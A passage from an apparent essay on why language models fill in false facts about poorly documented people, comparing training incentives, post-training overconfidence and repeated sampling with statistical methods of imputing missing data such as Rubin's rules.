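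Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied how often facts were repeated in training. They began with bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. Each training fact was a list of six items about a film: an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. As the share of facts that appeared only once went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theory allows this smaller increase because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

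They then fine-tuned four small, older models (two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2) on invented biographies. The models again produced fewer falsehoods when fewer of the biographies appeared only once. If calibration forces errors, worse calibration should reduce them, so the researchers also repeated a small part of the data to make the models overconfident about it. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced hallucination by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, but early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

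These figures come from free generation, in which the model can stick to people it has learned well. When someone asks about a surveyor, the user has already chosen the subject. When Miao and Kearns gave T5-Small a name and had it complete a fact about that person, repetition left the error rate about the same. The experiments support the predicted link between one-off facts and false statements, but they don't show how to prevent fill-ins.

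### Why tests reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues state this as a formal result. For example, a model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers scores about one point on average, while a model that abstains scores 0.

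Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other could give partial credit. They argue that developers who compete on such scores end up with models that guess. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same argument. The argument is plausible, but training doesn't usually optimize benchmark scores directly. The effect has to come through developers' decisions about what to train on and which version to release, and neither paper measures that effect. Penalizing errors in grading would change the incentive, and telling a model to answer only above a stated confidence would specify when a guess is worthwhile.

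### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the effect of training incentives directly. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it makes up much of post-training. Some of those examples ask about things the base model never learned. Kang and colleagues call such examples unfamiliar, and identify them by how badly the base model does on them. Their hypothesis is that the model learns one response distribution that works best for all the unfamiliar examples together, which they call a "blind guess":

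P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples i

L is the training loss, and sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i. P doesn't depend on the question. Under the hypothesis, the model will fall back on P_unf when a later question is unfamiliar.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of a set of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the first version, the correct letters were spread evenly. In the second, they were spread evenly for familiar questions, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. Both resulting models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C.

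Kang and colleagues also trained two models to answer some trivia questions with "I don't know". The first was trained to give this reply to unfamiliar questions, and the second to the same number of questions chosen at random. The first model said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar, while the second said it regardless of familiarity. So a model can learn when to abstain, but only if its training examples link abstaining to what it doesn't know.

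They also tried reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards instead of target answers. Both reward schemes gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but abstaining earned −3 in one scheme and 0 in the other. If a guess is right with probability p, its expected reward is 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3. The table gives the expected reward for a random choice among four options, as in the experiment, and for two other cases with the same rewards.

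| Guess | Chance of being right | Expected reward | Best choice if abstaining earns −3 | Best choice if abstaining earns 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of four options | 25% | −1.75 | guess | abstain |
| A stranger's birthday | 0.3% | −2.99 | guess | abstain |
| "A" for a surveyor | 70% | +0.50 | guess | guess |

The trained models behaved as the calculation for four options predicts. On unfamiliar questions, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed at random, and the one that lost nothing abstained. In the surveyor case, answering "A" has a positive expected reward even under the scheme that favors caution. A penalty for errors stops guesses that are usually wrong, but it can leave in place guesses based on a strong demographic prior.

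Kang and colleagues' hypothesis differs from the thesis in one respect. Their blind guess ignores the question, like filling every blank in a column from the same distribution, whereas a demographic guess changes with the type of name. Their test questions don't settle which is right for people, because the letters A to D have no equivalent of a name type. The earlier evidence that answers vary with names suggests that models still use whatever a name reveals. I suspect that fine-tuning teaches models to state a specific place flatly, and that they choose the place based on the group the name suggests, but Kang and colleagues didn't test this.

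### What post-training does to confidence

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens of its answer, and counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%. Each base model produced between 38 and 104 of these confident errors. Each post-trained version produced between 560 and 2,061, which was 10 to 35 times as many as its base model. Most wrong answers still fell below 95%, including about seven in eight of those from the post-trained Qwen3-8B.

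The chat format explains only part of the increase. When Huang and colleagues removed it and gave three post-trained models plain questions, the models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions.

They also followed one model, Llama 3.1 8B, through a publicly documented series of post-training steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Direct preference optimization trains it on pairs of responses, one marked as better. The last step is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

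| Model after | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference optimization | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Post-training made the model more confident overall, and most of the increase was on correct answers. But its confidence also became a less reliable indicator of whether an answer was correct.

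Huang and colleagues propose that preference training can make a model more certain even when it has learned nothing that supports either response. The loss keeps falling as the model favors the better response more strongly, however large the gap between the two already is. This pressure weakens as the gap grows, so how far the model goes depends on how long training lasts.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's tables disagree, giving 63, 97 and 186 confident errors for the same Mistral-7B base model. One table shows the model's accuracy falling from 52% to 42% after post-training, while another shows it rising on both sets of questions. The direction of the effect is better supported. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that post-trained models were worse calibrated than base models, whatever the chat format, and OpenAI's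 tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions showed the same change after reinforcement learning. For the surveyors, this would mean that post-training moves a split of roughly 70/20/10 closer to certainty in "A".

### Whether the fact is really missing

If a model had learned the true answer but gave a wrong one slightly higher probability, the true answer should be near the top of its ranking. Huang and colleagues checked this for confident errors by ranking the true answer's first token among all tokens. On TriviaQA, which covers better-known subjects, the median rank was 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen-8B. On PopQA's long-tail questions, it was 42 for Mistral and 16 for Qwen. The true answer's first token ranked below 100th in 35% of Mistral's long-tail errors and 19% of Qwen's.

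Huang and colleagues conclude that these models lack the long-tail facts. The ranks fit that explanation but don't prove it. A rank of 42 is still high in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. It could reflect a trace of the fact, or the model may only have learned what kind of answer fits the question. A model may also rank an answer low for one question but produce it in another context.

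Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that this second possibility is common. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the article text up to the point where the answer appears. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could then supply the answer, either by completing the text or by answering a question. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. But when asked without the article and without extra reasoning, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts.

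Rarity affected recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Among the encoded facts, it recalled 85% of the popular ones but only 63% of the rare ones. These figures suggest that many errors about little-known subjects are failures to retrieve facts the model has encoded.

The recall test was strict, since a model had to answer four questions about each fact, including two that gave the answer and asked for the subject. The encoding test may have been generous, because a model could infer the answer from clues in an article's opening. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, but an AI model made most of those judgments. More importantly, even the least viewed people on Wikipedia have an article, unlike the surveyors.

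Model size probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Huang and colleagues tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). In Calderon and colleagues' tests of the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor recalled fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Similarly, in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the smallest Qwen3.5 model gave no verified answer to 81% of 1,094 long-tail questions, compared with 8.5% for the largest. A small model's error is therefore more likely than a frontier model's to come from a missing fact.

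A model can also partly learn a fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight models on invented facts and found that the models could tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the right answer. GPT 5.4 showed a similar gap for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. For winning lottery numbers, which few pages repeat, the models never became reliable at both tasks for any year.

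Extra reasoning helps mainly when the model has encoded the fact. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. So it might recover the birthplace of a minor politician who has a Wikipedia article, but it can only refine the guess for a surveyor who never appears in the training corpus.

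## What does the statistics of missing data say about a single best guess?

If a model has only a surveyor's name type and occupation to go on, "A" is the best single guess at the birthplace. But statisticians advise against filling a whole table with best guesses, because the table can misrepresent the group even when each guess is the best available.

### Three policies for the 100 surveyors

A model that has learned the group's 70/20/10 split can answer "A" every time, draw a country at random in those proportions, or report the proportions.

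| Policy | Correct answers out of 100 | Surveyors from A, B and C in the finished table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer "A" | 70 | 100, 0, 0 |
| Draw at random | 54 on average | about 70, 20, 10 |
| Report the proportions | no single answer to mark | 70, 20, 10 expected |

For a question about one person, answering "A" is better than drawing a country at random, because a draw is right only when it matches the true country. A genealogist who can write to only one national archive should choose A's, since drawing at random would sometimes mean writing to C's for no good reason.

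For a table of all 100 people, random draws are better. Suppose the surveyors all work in A and a historian wants to know how many came from abroad. A table of best guesses gives zero, while a table of random draws gives about 30, give or take five, although it is often wrong about which people came from abroad.

Reporting the proportions works for both the genealogist, who learns that B is the next archive to try, and the historian, who can add up the probabilities to get 30. Anyone with the proportions can also work out the best guess or make the draws, but nobody can recover the proportions from the answer "A". The practical drawback is that most data analysis software expects one value in each cell.

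### Why a good prediction can be a bad imputation

Surveys are usually meant to measure populations, so any one respondent's income matters little. For this reason, Andridge and Little (2010), in *A Review of Hot Deck Imputation for Survey Non-response*, describe the aim of imputation as supplying plausible values rather than the best possible predictions.

Van Buuren's textbook *Flexible Imputation of Missing Data* compares two ways of filling in missing values in a section called *Imputation is not prediction*. In 1,000 simulated datasets, van Buuren deleted some values and filled them in with regression predictions, with and without added random noise. The root mean squared difference from the deleted values was 0.725 without noise and 1.025 with it. The ratio is almost exactly the square root of 2, as expected, because the noise varies about as much as the true values do around the predictions,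 which doubles the variance of the error.

By that measure, the plain predictions did much better. But they gave a biased estimate of how the variables were related, with confidence intervals that were too narrow. The method with the better accuracy score can therefore do more damage to a later analysis.

The exception is a missing value that the rest of the row nearly determines. Kalton and Kasprzyk's *Imputing for Missing Survey Responses* (1982) describes a survey that asked wage earners for their quarterly earnings, hourly pay, weekly hours and weeks worked. When someone left out the earnings, multiplying the other three answers gave a good estimate. A surveyor's name and occupation give much less information about where the surveyor was born.

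Little and Rubin (2019), in *Statistical Analysis with Missing Data*, quote a warning from 1983 that imputation is "both seductive and dangerous". It is dangerous partly because users come to believe that their data are complete.

### What typical values do to a table

Filling in missing values with typical ones reduces the spread of the data. In *Ad-hoc solutions*, another section of the textbook, van Buuren uses daily air measurements in which 24% of the ozone readings are missing. Replacing each missing reading with the average lowered the standard deviation of ozone from 33 to 28.7.

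Filling in missing values also strengthens or weakens the relations between variables, depending on the method. On the days with complete records, the correlation between ozone and solar radiation was 0.35. Filling every gap with the same average lowered it to 0.30, because the filled-in values did not vary with solar radiation. Filling the gaps with predictions based on solar radiation raised it to 0.39, because those predictions all lie exactly on a line.

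The same happens with names and birthplaces. Suppose that 20% of surveyors with a second type of name come from A, 70% from B and 10% from C. The share born in A is then 70% for the first name type and 20% for the second, a gap of 50 percentage points. If half the birthplaces in each group are missing at random and someone fills each blank with the group's most common country, the shares become 85% and 10%, and the gap grows to 75 points. Filling every blank with A, regardless of the name, would shrink the gap to 25 points.

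This suggests a way to test Kang and colleagues' proposed "blind guess", which ignores the question. If a model filled in a table of names and birthplaces, blind guesses would weaken the link between the two, while guesses from a demographic prior would exaggerate it.

Filling in missing data with typical values also makes estimates look too precise. Suppose we know the ages of 50 out of 100 surveyors, and those ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. The standard error of their average, which indicates how far it is likely to be from the average of the wider population, is 10/√50, or 1.4 years. If we fill in that average for the other 50, the standard deviation drops to about 7 years. Applied to all 100 ages, the usual formula then gives a standard error of 7/√100, or 0.7 years, which is half the original figure even though we have no new data.

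### Counting people with obesity

Van Buuren's example *Correct prevalence estimates from self-reported data* shows how using best guesses can undercount part of a population. Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters, and adults with a BMI of 30 or more count as obese. People tend to overstate their height and understate their weight, so BMI from self-reports is 1 to 2 points too low on average. Researchers have proposed at least 36 equations that predict a person's true BMI from the self-report, but obesity estimates corrected this way were often still too low.

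Converting each prediction to "obese" or "not obese" gives too low a total, even if the equation's predictions are unbiased. Suppose that 100 people have a predicted BMI of 29, 60 people have a predicted BMI of 31, and 30% of each group are really on the other side of 30. Then 60 people would be classified as obese, but the true total is 72, made up of 42 of those 60 and 30 of the other 100. The errors would cancel out if the groups were the same size, but a BMI just below 30 is more common than one just above it.

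Van Buuren's solution keeps the spread around each prediction. A group of 1,257 Dutch adults had both measured and self-reported heights and weights, while a survey of another 803 had only self-reports. Van Buuren filled in the missing measurements ten times, each time with values that varied as much as real measurements do. The estimated share with obesity rose from 15.2% to 19.5%, and its standard error rose from 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Nobody measured the 803 people, so the 19.5% can't be checked against a true figure. The larger standard error is appropriate because a self-report carries less information than a measurement.

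### Rubin's rules

The method in that example, multiple imputation, grew out of a problem at the US Census Bureau. The bureau filled in missing incomes in its Current Population Survey with values from similar respondents, a method called hot deck. According to van Buuren's *Historic overview*, Fritz Scheuren, who was working on a joint project with the bureau in 1977, saw that the variance couldn't be properly calculated this way. He asked the statistician Donald Rubin for an alternative, and Rubin proposed completing the dataset several times.

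Rubin (1996), in *Multiple Imputation After 18+ Years*, explains that the method is meant for public databases, whose users did not build them and generally have only software for complete data. That software can read each completed version as an ordinary table, and the differences between versions show how uncertain the filled-in values are. Someone reading a chatbot's answer is in a similar position to those users, because the answer comes without an account of how the model produced it.

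An analyst runs the same calculation on each of the m completed datasets. Dataset i gives an estimate Qᵢ and a variance Uᵢ, which is the square of the standard error. Rubin's rules, set out in *Why and when multiple imputation works*, then combine the results:

Pooled estimate: Q̄ = (1/m) Σ Qᵢ

Within-imputation variance: Ū = (1/m) Σ Uᵢ

Between-imputation variance: B = Σ (Qᵢ − Q̄)² / (m − 1)

Total variance: T = Ū + (1 + 1/m) B

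Ū is the ordinary uncertainty from studying a sample rather than everyone. B is the additional uncertainty due to the missing values. The extra B/m is there because m is finite, so new draws would change the pooled estimate slightly.

Suppose a researcher wants to know the mean age of a country's surveyors and has a random sample of 25. Surveyors' ages are known to have a standard deviation of 10 years, but the records give the ages of only five people in the sample. The researcher fills in the 20 missing ages five times and gets mean ages of 40, 44, 47, 51 and 43. Each mean has a variance of 10²/25 = 4, or a standard error of 2.

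The pooled mean is 45. The five results differ from it by −5, −1, 2, 6 and −2, and the squares of these differences add up to 70. So B is 70/4 = 17.5, and

T = 4 + 1.2 × 17.5 = 25

The standard error is therefore 5 years, not 2. The proportion of the variance due to the missing ages is

λ = (1 + 1/m) B / T = 21/25 = 0.84

Van Buuren advises that when λ is above 0.5, the method of filling the blanks influences the result more than the analysis that follows.

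A researcher with only one completed dataset would see no sign of this. The dataset with a mean of 40 gives a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 44 years, and the one with a mean of 51 gives 47 to 55, so the two intervals don't overlap. The pooled interval runs from about 33 to 57. It extends about 2.5 standard errors on each side, instead of the usual two, because Rubin's formula for the degrees of freedom, (m − 1)/λ², gives only 5.7.

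Completing the dataset more often would help only a little. If B stayed at 17.5, even an unlimited number of imputations would reduce the standard error only to 4.6. The rest of the uncertainty comes from having five known ages.

### Why one fitted model is too certain

For multiple imputation to be proper, the draws must also reflect uncertainty about the imputation model. Rubin's formal definition starts from a complete sample and considers the different values that could go missing from it. On average across these possibilities, the pooled estimate and the within-imputation variance should match the estimate and variance from the complete sample. The between-imputation variance should reflect how much the pooled estimate changes when different values go missing. A method can meet these conditions for one quantity, such as a mean, and fail them for another.

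In *How to generate multiple imputations*, van Buuren explains the method using a Mr. Whiteside's records of weekly gas use and outdoor temperature at a house in England. If the gas figure for a week at 5°C is missing, a regression line through the other weeks gives 5.49 − 0.29 × 5 = 4.04 thousand cubic feet. A better method adds random noise to 4.04, because real weeks scatter around the line. But the line is also an estimate, which would have been slightly different with a different set of weeks. Proper imputation therefore draws a new plausible line for each completed dataset and then adds the noise.

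Van Buuren compared these methods in 10,000 simulations based on the house, with half the gas figures missing and five imputations for the methods that use random draws. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true slope of the line 95% of the time.

| How the blanks are filled | Intervals that contain the true slope |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction from one line | 65.2% |
| Prediction from one line, plus noise | 90.8% |
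| A new line each time, plus noise | 95.1% |

Most of the improvement came from adding noise. Uncertainty about the line matters more when there is less data, as in the example of the 25 surveyors. Suppose the researcher treats the average of the five known ages as exact and draws the other 20 ages around it. The 20 draws largely average out, so B would be only about 3.2 and the standard error about 2.8 years. That standard error is too small, because the average of the five known ages alone has a standard error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 years, and the invented ages add no information.

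With proper imputation, the researcher would first draw a plausible average for each dataset and then draw the 20 ages around it. B would be about 16 and the standard error about 4.8, slightly higher than the 4.5 that the five known ages support, because there are only five imputations.

With a large sample, the fitted model has little uncertainty and the shortcut does little harm, but van Buuren points out that the relevant sample size is that of the subgroup. If 7,000 of the 10,000 surveyors with a certain name type in a corpus come from A, the 70% share has a standard error of about half a percentage point. If the corpus describes only ten such surveyors and seven come from A, the standard error is about 14 points. Draws from a fixed 70/20/10 split look the same in both cases. A corpus of trillions of words may contain only ten such surveyors, and a trained language model has only one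 set of weights.

In 1992 Robert Fay criticized multiple imputation by constructing examples in which it systematically understated the covariance, a measure of how closely two variables move together. Xiao-Li Meng replied that Fay's imputation models had left out relations that the later analysis needed. Similarly, if someone fills in missing birthplaces from names alone and then compares surveyors with nurses, the comparison will understate any real difference between the occupations.

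Nielsen (2003), in *Proper and Improper Multiple Imputation*, shows that even Bayesian draws, the standard way to include uncertainty about the model, are not always proper. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, stresses that what people can learn from incomplete data depends on which assumptions they find credible. An important assumption here is that undocumented surveyors resemble documented ones.

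### Borrowing from donors

Donor methods fill a blank with a real value from someone else in the data. Andridge and Little describe how the Census Bureau does this in the Current Population Survey. The bureau sorts people into cells by characteristics such as age, sex and race, then fills in a person's missing answer with one from another person in the same cell. It fills in employment status first, then industry and occupation, then earnings, so each step can use the values from earlier steps. It uses about 100 cells for employment status and many thousands for earnings.

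Small cells cause problems. In the sequential version that Kalton and Kasprzyk describe, a computer goes through the records in order and fills each blank with the most recent answer from the same cell, so several blanks in a row all receive the same donor's answer. Some cells have no donor at all. For income questions, the bureau merged such cells with others until it found a match. A model that has learned nothing about surveyors with a certain type of name might similarly rely on what it has learned about everyone with such names, although its network needn't contain anything like cells.

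*Predictive mean matching*, which van Buuren also used for the obesity estimate, predicts the missing value by regression and finds a few complete cases, typically five, with the closest predicted values. It then picks one of these donors at random and copies its actual value. For the missing gas figure, the donors would be weeks with similar predicted gas use. In proper versions of the method, the regression also varies from one completed dataset to the next.

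Predictive mean matching takes every value from a real case, called a donor, so it never produces an impossible value such as a negative height. But it can't produce a value that isn't already on record, and it needs enough donors. In van Buuren's simulations with half of the outcomes missing, using five donors, 95% intervals contained the true slope 95.1% of the time with 1,000 cases but only 87.6% with 50. With so few cases, some of the donors are poor matches.

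A borrowed value looks realistic whether or not it is correct. A biography that says Martin Monperrus earned his doctorate at the University of Bordeaux looks plausible, because Bordeaux awards doctorates in computer science, but he earned it at Rennes.

### A population of typical people

Suppose someone asks a model for the biographies of 1,000 undocumented surveyors and puts the answers in a table with five attributes. For each attribute, 70% of the real surveyors share the most common value, and the model always gives that value. Everyone in the table therefore has the most common value for all five attributes. If the attributes were independent, this would be true of only 17% of the real surveyors (0.7⁵). Attributes tend to be correlated, so the true share would probably be higher, but it can't exceed 70%.

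A spot check could easily miss this, because each column is right 70% of the time, which may seem acceptable for such obscure people. The problem appears only in the totals, where nobody comes from B or C. GPT-5.4 mini labeled 91% of Dasanaike's racially balanced sample of voters as White, so anyone who used its labels to describe the sample would have been badly misled.

Adding some randomness to the model's answers reduces the problem but doesn't necessarily remove it. At a temperature of 0.5, the table would list about 91% of the surveyors as born in A, and about 65% of its birthplaces would be correct. It would contain more errors than a table of best guesses and still misstate the group's proportions.

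The errors in a biography can also build on one another, because a birthplace that a model has filled in affects what it writes next. If it gives A as the birthplace of someone born in B, it may go on to choose a school, a university and a first employer typical of people from A. The Current Population Survey also uses earlier imputed values to fill in later ones, but it takes each value from an actual respondent. A model that always continues with the most likely value can produce a life story that is consistent and typical but wrong.

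Kalton and Kasprzyk require, at a minimum, that every imputed value in a dataset be flagged. An analyst can then see how much of a column is imputed, or ignore those values and handle the gaps another way. A table compiled from a model's answers normally has no such flags, so an analyst can't tell which birthplaces the model recalled and which it filled in.

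## Does sampling a model many times amount to multiple imputation?

A language model can give different answers to the same question. If a historian asks ten times where a surveyor was born and gets "A" seven times, "B" twice and "C" once, the spread shows uncertainty that a single "A" would not show. This spread resembles the spread between completed datasets in multiple imputation, a comparison van Buuren develops in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*.

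### How the two procedures correspond

Van Buuren considers questions that come with a passage containing the answer. When part of the passage is missing, the model has to answer from what remains, and each sampled answer counts as one plausible completion of the missing information. By the standards of multiple imputation, a good model's answers should vary more when more information is missing.

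| Multiple imputation | Repeated sampling |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity of interest, Q | The correct answer |
| Observed and missing predictors | The part of the passage the model sees and the part it doesn't |
| Imputation model | Implicit in the language model |
| Analysis model | The same language model, answering the question |
| Estimate from one completed dataset | One sampled answer |
| Pooled estimate | The distribution of sampled answers |
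| Within-imputation variance, Ū | Probability of one answer's tokens (not used) |
| Between-imputation variance, B | Response entropy |
| Total variance, T, and the share due to missingness, λ | Not estimated |

Some rows of the table correspond more closely than others. Multiple imputation fills in the blanks in one step and analyzes the result in another. A language model answers without writing out the missing passage, so the idea that it first imputes the passage is an interpretation.

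Entropy replaces variance because most answers are words. If the answers are numbers, Rubin's rules for pooling apply directly. Van Buuren gives the example of a model that estimates a child's developmental score from a caregiver's incomplete report. But without a usable Ū, the method can't measure what share of the total uncertainty comes from the missing information.

### Three measures

Let pₖ be the share of sampled answers that give answer k. Van Buuren uses three measures:

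Modal confidence: c = the largest pₖ

Response entropy: H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Resolution ratio: ρ = (H₀ − H) / H₀, or 0 if this is negative

H₀ is the entropy when the model sees no passage, and H is the entropy when it sees some or all of the passage. The resolution ratio is the share of the initial uncertainty that the passage removes.

One question asks for the theme of Super Bowl 50, which the passage gives as "golden anniversary". Without the passage, the model answered "Celebration of Champions" in two of five samples and gave three other phrases once each. Modal confidence was 0.4, and entropy was −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.33. With the passage, every answer was the same, so entropy was 0 and the resolution ratio was 1.

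Modal confidence depends only on how often the most common answer appears, so it would still be 0.4 if the five answers had split 2–2–1. Entropy would fall to 1.05 because there would be fewer distinct answers.

More information reduces entropy only on average. A document stating that a surveyor's parents often moved between countries could make the birthplace less certain than it was given the name alone. The ratio would then be negative, and the formula would set it to zero.

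### Removing the passage

For the experiment, van Buuren took 400 passages from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles, and one question about each passage. GPT-4o mini answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, in one to three words. The prompt included the whole passage, the first half, the first 30%, the first 10%, or none of it.

| Pattern | Answers with the whole passage | Answers with no passage | Questions |
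| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorized | always right | always right | 54 (13.5%) |
| Biased | always right | always the same wrong answer | 41 (10.2%) |
| Uncertain | always right | varied | 175 (43.8%) |
| Other | not always right | any | 130 (32.5%) |

Across all 400 questions, accuracy fell and entropy rose as the passage got shorter, which fits the criterion. Giving the model the whole passage removed about 81% of the entropy it showed with no passage.

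Van Buuren also examined the 148 questions for which the passage made the most difference. With no passage, accuracy on these fell to 0.05, but modal confidence was still 0.52, meaning that the most common answer made up about half of the sample.

The rise in entropy on these 148 questions is weak evidence because van Buuren chose them partly for having high entropy without the passage and almost none with it. In the full sample, which avoids this problem, entropy had a modest advantage over modal confidence. When the model saw half the passage, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 19% for modal confidence.

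The experiment also differs from the surveyors' case because it withheld documents about subjects that Wikipedia covers and did not compare well-documented people with obscure ones. A direct test would ask the same question about people mentioned thousands of times, dozens of times or never in the corpus.

Such a test would need to check the size of the spread as well as whether it changes in the right direction. For a surveyor the model has learned nothing about, the entropy should match the 0.80 of the group's 70/20/10 split. A model whose entropy rose from 0 to 0.3 would satisfy the criterion but still understate the uncertainty. And if 99% of people with a certain name type came from A, a model should almost always answer "A" for them, however poorly documented they are.

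### When every answer is the same

Resampling can't reveal a wrong answer that the model always repeats. On one of the 41 biased questions, GPT-4o mini always expanded AFC as the Asian organization until it was given the passage, after which it always answered correctly. Entropy was zero both with and without the passage, so the resolution ratio was also zero and didn't reflect the correction.

The biased pattern wasn't rare. There were 216 questions that the model always got right with the passage but not without it. In 41 of these, about one in five, the ten answers gave no sign of a problem.

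Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such mistakes self-consistent errors. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. As models improve, repeated wrong answers may therefore make up a growing share of their errors.

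Reasoning before answering can also make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested each of two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. On five sets of mathematics and exam questions, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on one multiple-choice test, the chance of a match rose from 60% to 75%. These tests mostly involve solving problems, so the effect on questions about obscure people could differ.

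A strong demographic prior can produce the same pattern. Suppose post-training has sharpened a model's probabilities for a surveyor's birthplace from 70/20/10 to 98/1/1. At a temperature of 0.7, ten samples have a 97% chance of all being "A". For the 30 surveyors born elsewhere, nearly every set of samples would be unanimous and wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes the general point that entropy is zero both for a fact the model has learned well and for a mistake it always repeats.

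### Temperature and the number of samples

The spread of the answers also depends on the software's sampling settings. The table shows what sampling would produce if a model had learned the surveyors' 70/20/10 split exactly and output each country's name as a single token.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 0.35 |
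| 0.7 | 81% | 14% | 5% | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 59% | 25% | 16% | 0.95 |

Changing the sampling temperature does not change what the model has learned. Only a temperature of 1 reproduces the learned probabilities, and the 0.7 that van Buuren used lowers the entropy by about a quarter. In multiple imputation, the spread of the imputed values comes from the data and the imputation model, and the analyst has no comparable setting to adjust.

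The sampling temperature affects later analysis. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) filled in missing survey answers at different temperatures using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on tables instead of text. They then calculated 95% confidence intervals from the completed data. When TabPFN always chose the most likely answer, the intervals contained the correct value only 42% of the time. Coverage rose to 90% at a temperature of 1 and fell to 66% at 1.5. A temperature of 1 won't always work best for a chatbot, because post-training may already have distorted its probabilities.

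The entropy measured from ten samples also can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30, which it reaches when all ten answers differ. If a birthday is equally likely to be any of 365 dates, the true entropy is 5.90. A model that spread its answers over only 100 dates would probably also give ten different answers, and so the same measured entropy.

Ten samples can miss small amounts of uncertainty too. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, all ten samples will still match about 35% of the time.

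### One set of weights

Even with more samples and a better temperature, repeated sampling would still leave out uncertainty about the model's parameters. Proper multiple imputation redraws the imputation model's parameters for each completed dataset, whereas repeated sampling uses the same weights every time.

If a model learned the 70/20/10 split from only ten documented surveyors, the 70% share is uncertain by about 14 percentage points. If a historian had the model fill in the birthplaces of 100 other surveyors many times, each table would show about 30 people born outside A, give or take 5. That margin should be about 15 people, because the 70% share is itself uncertain.

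By Rubin's definition, the procedure is therefore improper. Holtdirk and colleagues reach the same conclusion about drawing imputations from a language model.

Retraining is one way to include the missing uncertainty. Hossain and Milani (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared several imputation methods on five numerical datasets. Some can produce multiple imputations either by training repeatedly from different random starting points or by sampling one trained model. Only repeated training lets the parameters vary, but it didn't always give better calibration. It was slightly better for GAIN, which trains two competing networks, while sampling was better for a diffusion model, which generates values by gradually removing noise. The comparison wasn't quite even, because it used five training runs but 20 or 50 samples.

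Training a large language model even five times would be extremely expensive. Starting each run from different random weights would also leave the corpus unchanged, so if it described only ten relevant surveyors, every run would train on the same ten.

### Asking several models

A cheaper approach is to ask models that different companies have already trained. The entropy of their pooled answers has two parts, as *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) explains:

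entropy of pooled answers = average entropy within each model + disagreement between models

Suppose one model answers "A" 98% of the time and "B" otherwise, while another does the reverse. Each has an entropy of 0.10. The pooled answers are half "A" and half "B", with an entropy of 0.69, so 0.59 comes from disagreement between the models, which sampling either one alone wouldn't show.

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took two responses from each model instead of ten from one. They could better identify wrong responses when they added disagreement between models to the spread within one model. This helped most where a model's own responses hardly varied. They argue that the models must be truly different, since slightly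 altered copies of one model would mostly repeat its mistakes.

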